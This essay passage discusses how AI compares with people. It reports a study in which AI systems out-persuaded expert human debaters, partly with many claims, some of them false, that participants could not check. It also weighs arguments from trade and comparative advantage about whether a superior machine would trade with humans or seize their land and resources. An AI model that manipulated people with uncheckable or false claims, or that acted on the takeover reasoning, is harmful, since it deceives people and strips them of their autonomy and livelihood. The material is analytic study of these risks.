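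The researchers gave the human persuaders strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best, and gave some of them a lot of help. They chose the "selected" members of the public through a tournament with more than a thousand entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

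| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected members of the public | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human belonged to. No individual human did reliably better than the AI average.

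The coached debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then used more facts and wrote longer messages, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance.

Limiting the AI to about the debaters' length and speed worked much better, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Debaters had taken about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. At 250 words a minute, reading one of the AI's normal replies takes 70 seconds, and reading a debater's takes 13. Participants therefore spent most of a conversation with the AI reading arguments, but much of a conversation with a debater waiting for a reply.

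Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from the number of factual claims it could fit in, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 under the limits. Across groups of humans and AI systems, a group's average number of claims predicted its average shift very well. This explanation is less certain than the effect of the limits, because groups that made more claims may have differed in other ways too.

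The accuracy of the claims made little difference. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the claims were false, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. They might have caught many of the errors if they'd had an afternoon and a search engine, but nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes while following the argument.

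In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a fundraising firm that had collected more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a control conversation, the human persuaders raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the charity experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

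The participants were paid volunteers who chatted in writing with strangers about questions on which most of them had little at stake. People may be harder to persuade when they are choosing a government or talking to a friend they trust, and human persuaders may do better face to face. Participants also heard from only one persuader in each conversation, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a debater could answer the AI in front of the same person, or if both sides had an AI.

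Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading people to act against their own interests. These experiments don't quite test that, because someone who changes her mind about a policy or gives 20 pence to charity may not be acting against her interests. But they make it hard to believe that expert humans are close to the limit of persuasion in general, at least in writing.

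The most interesting result for the staircase is that the AI had no advantage over the coached debaters at human speed. As far as this study shows, the AI supplied ordinary arguments faster than anyone could write or check them, rather than finding arguments beyond human invention or understanding. A weaker mind can therefore be moved by arguments it can't match even when it understands every sentence. It also means people can defend themselves by slowing the exchange down and checking the claims before they decide, much as Benjamin did better than Caruana because he had an hour on his clock. This defence only works if people are willing to use it, and it would help less against a machine that was also better than they are word for word.

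### Why we don't trade with ants

Minds that want different things can also make deals. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that ants could help us by cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, looking for leaks inside walls or leaving our kitchens when asked. She is answering the common objection that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with us, just as we don't trade with ants, which assumes that ants have nothing to offer.

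Grace also estimates what the ants would charge. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs about $3 if they accept sugar. She raises this to $5 to give the ants a reason to work for us instead of for themselves. She estimates that a colony of meat ants carries off about 70 grams a day when it strips a small carcass. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than that, so the ants could keep the floor clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. Grace says the figures are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong for ants to have nothing worth buying.

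In her view, the obstacle is communication. People can't tell a colony which jobs they want done or what they would give in return, and an ant may not remember a promise it made five minutes ago. A machine could talk to us, and even if we couldn't understand most of its concepts, a deal would need very few of them. If we could tell ants even "go over there and we won't kill you", both sides would be better off.

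Grace also points out that our position could be worse than the ants', because ants can do many things we can't, whereas machines may eventually be able to do everything we can. She still thinks we might remain useful for quite a while, and that even a creature with no skills can at least get out of the way.

Domestic animals suggest a further problem with her argument. Communication makes a deal possible, but a weaker party also needs some way to refuse a bad one. Horses understand people well enough to follow orders, and people give them hay in return. But people set both the work and the amount of hay, and they sell the horse when they no longer need it. We communicate with horses far better than with ants, yet the relationship is closer to command than to trade.

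### Being worse at everything and still gaining

The economic principle of comparative advantage gives a more general reason to expect that unequal parties can gain from trade, even when one side is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or inspect 20 bridges in a day, while a person can write one report or inspect one bridge.

| | Reports per day | Inspections per day | Reports given up for each inspection |
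|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a day, a person can write one report or inspect one bridge, while a machine can write a hundred reports or inspect twenty bridges. The machine could therefore write five reports in the time it takes to inspect one bridge. If it gives the person three reports in exchange for inspecting a bridge, she ends the day with three reports instead of the one she could have written. The machine gives up three reports but has time to write five more, so it gains two.

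The example assumes that the person has food and a home, and that the machine will let her keep them. Suppose the land and electricity that support her could run another machine for a tenth of each day. That would produce ten reports, while trading with her gains the machine only two. Even if she accepted the lowest wage worth working for, just over one report, the machine would gain less than four. If its only goal were to produce reports, it would do better to take the land than to trade with her.

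Comparative advantage shows that both sides can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone. It doesn't show that the stronger side will do better by trading than by seizing what the weaker side has, or that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. In 2024 Yudkowsky pointed out that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory when cars arrived. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs in 1960, but on most farms their work had become worth less than their feed.

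The weaker side can do well out of trade only if its work is worth more to the stronger side than anything else the stronger side could do with the resources needed for the weaker side's upkeep. The stronger side also has to lose more by seizing what it wants than it does in this example. That could happen if people can fight back or destroy what the machine wants, or if other machines would refuse to deal with one that steals. Laws that people enforce while they still can may have the same effect. The calculation also changes if the machine cares what happens to the person, which the example leaves out.

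### Whether a higher step brings higher status

Most people think it is worse to kill a chimpanzee than an ant, and much worse to kill a human than a chimpanzee. If moral standing rises with cognitive capacity, a mind smarter than ours might matter more than we do. It might then be right, and not just possible, for such a mind to put its interests before ours.

Philosophers have discussed the moral status of smarter minds mainly in the case of enhanced humans, people with mental abilities far above the normal range because of drugs or genetic changes. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement would give anyone a higher moral status. On a common view, anyone above a certain threshold in the capacity to act for reasons and answer for what they do is a person. People above it differ greatly in how well they reason, but we don't usually think a brilliant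 judge has a stronger right to life than a slow-witted gardener. If large differences above the threshold don't affect moral status now, it is unclear why even larger ones should.

Thomas Douglas argued in *Human Enhancement and Supra-Personal Moral Status* (2013) that people who accept a threshold in moral status between other animals and persons have no obvious reason to rule out another one above persons. Chimpanzees presumably can't imagine the capacity that gives us our special status, so our inability to name a capacity that would give a higher status is weak evidence that there isn't one.

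The practical worry is that if there were beings with a higher status than ours, it might be permissible to sacrifice one of us to save one of them. Many people would already accept the death of a mouse to save a human life. Douglas accepts that ordinary humans might lose some of their protection in this way, but answers that protection overall need not be worse distributed, because the new beings would have more of it.

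This dispute resembles the one about whether there is another threshold of understanding above us, but the two could have different answers, because a mind might grasp things that humans can't and still have the same rights as a human. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that what counts about animals is whether they can suffer, and on that view the threshold for persons matters less. A mouse has a claim on us for its own sake, but a brilliant machine that feels nothing does not. A machine that could suffer far more intensely than we can might have a very strong claim, even if it wasn't especially clever.

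A higher status for machines would not automatically lower ours. If our right not to be killed is based on our ability to reason and make plans for our lives, we would keep that right when something cleverer exists, because we would still have those abilities. But a right is only a standard for how others should treat us, and a machine might ignore it.

Many people therefore look at how humans treat other animals to predict how machines might treat humans. The record is bad. Humans kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, mostly chickens. Joe Carlsmith's *Killing the ants* describes how much harm people also cause through the things they use, the institutions they live under, and what they leave undone because something else takes priority.

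But how people treat an animal depends only loosely on its place on the staircase and heavily on what they want from it. Pigs do about as well as dogs on many tests of cognition, yet people in many countries keep dogs as companions and pigs in crowded sheds. Being useful to a stronger species can also make an animal very common without giving it a good life. At least 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, compared with probably fewer than 300,000 wild chimpanzees.

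Cleverness sometimes helps an animal. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health decided to stop supporting invasive research on chimpanzees, partly because of their similarity to humans, though researchers went on using millions of mice. The people who made this decision had the same kind of brain as those who had started the experiments decades earlier, so the change came from arguments and institutions. A more powerful mind may not follow the same course, although an optimist could read the decision as a sign that minds that think better come to care about more creatures.

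Humans are also the only species we can generalise from, and evolution gave them a taste for meat. A machine would have no such taste unless its makers or its training gave it an equivalent, and people have at least some influence over both. How people treat wild animals is a better guide to what might happen with a machine that is not hostile to us and has no use for us. Wild animals have suffered their greatest losses from people who needed the land and wanted nothing from the animals themselves.
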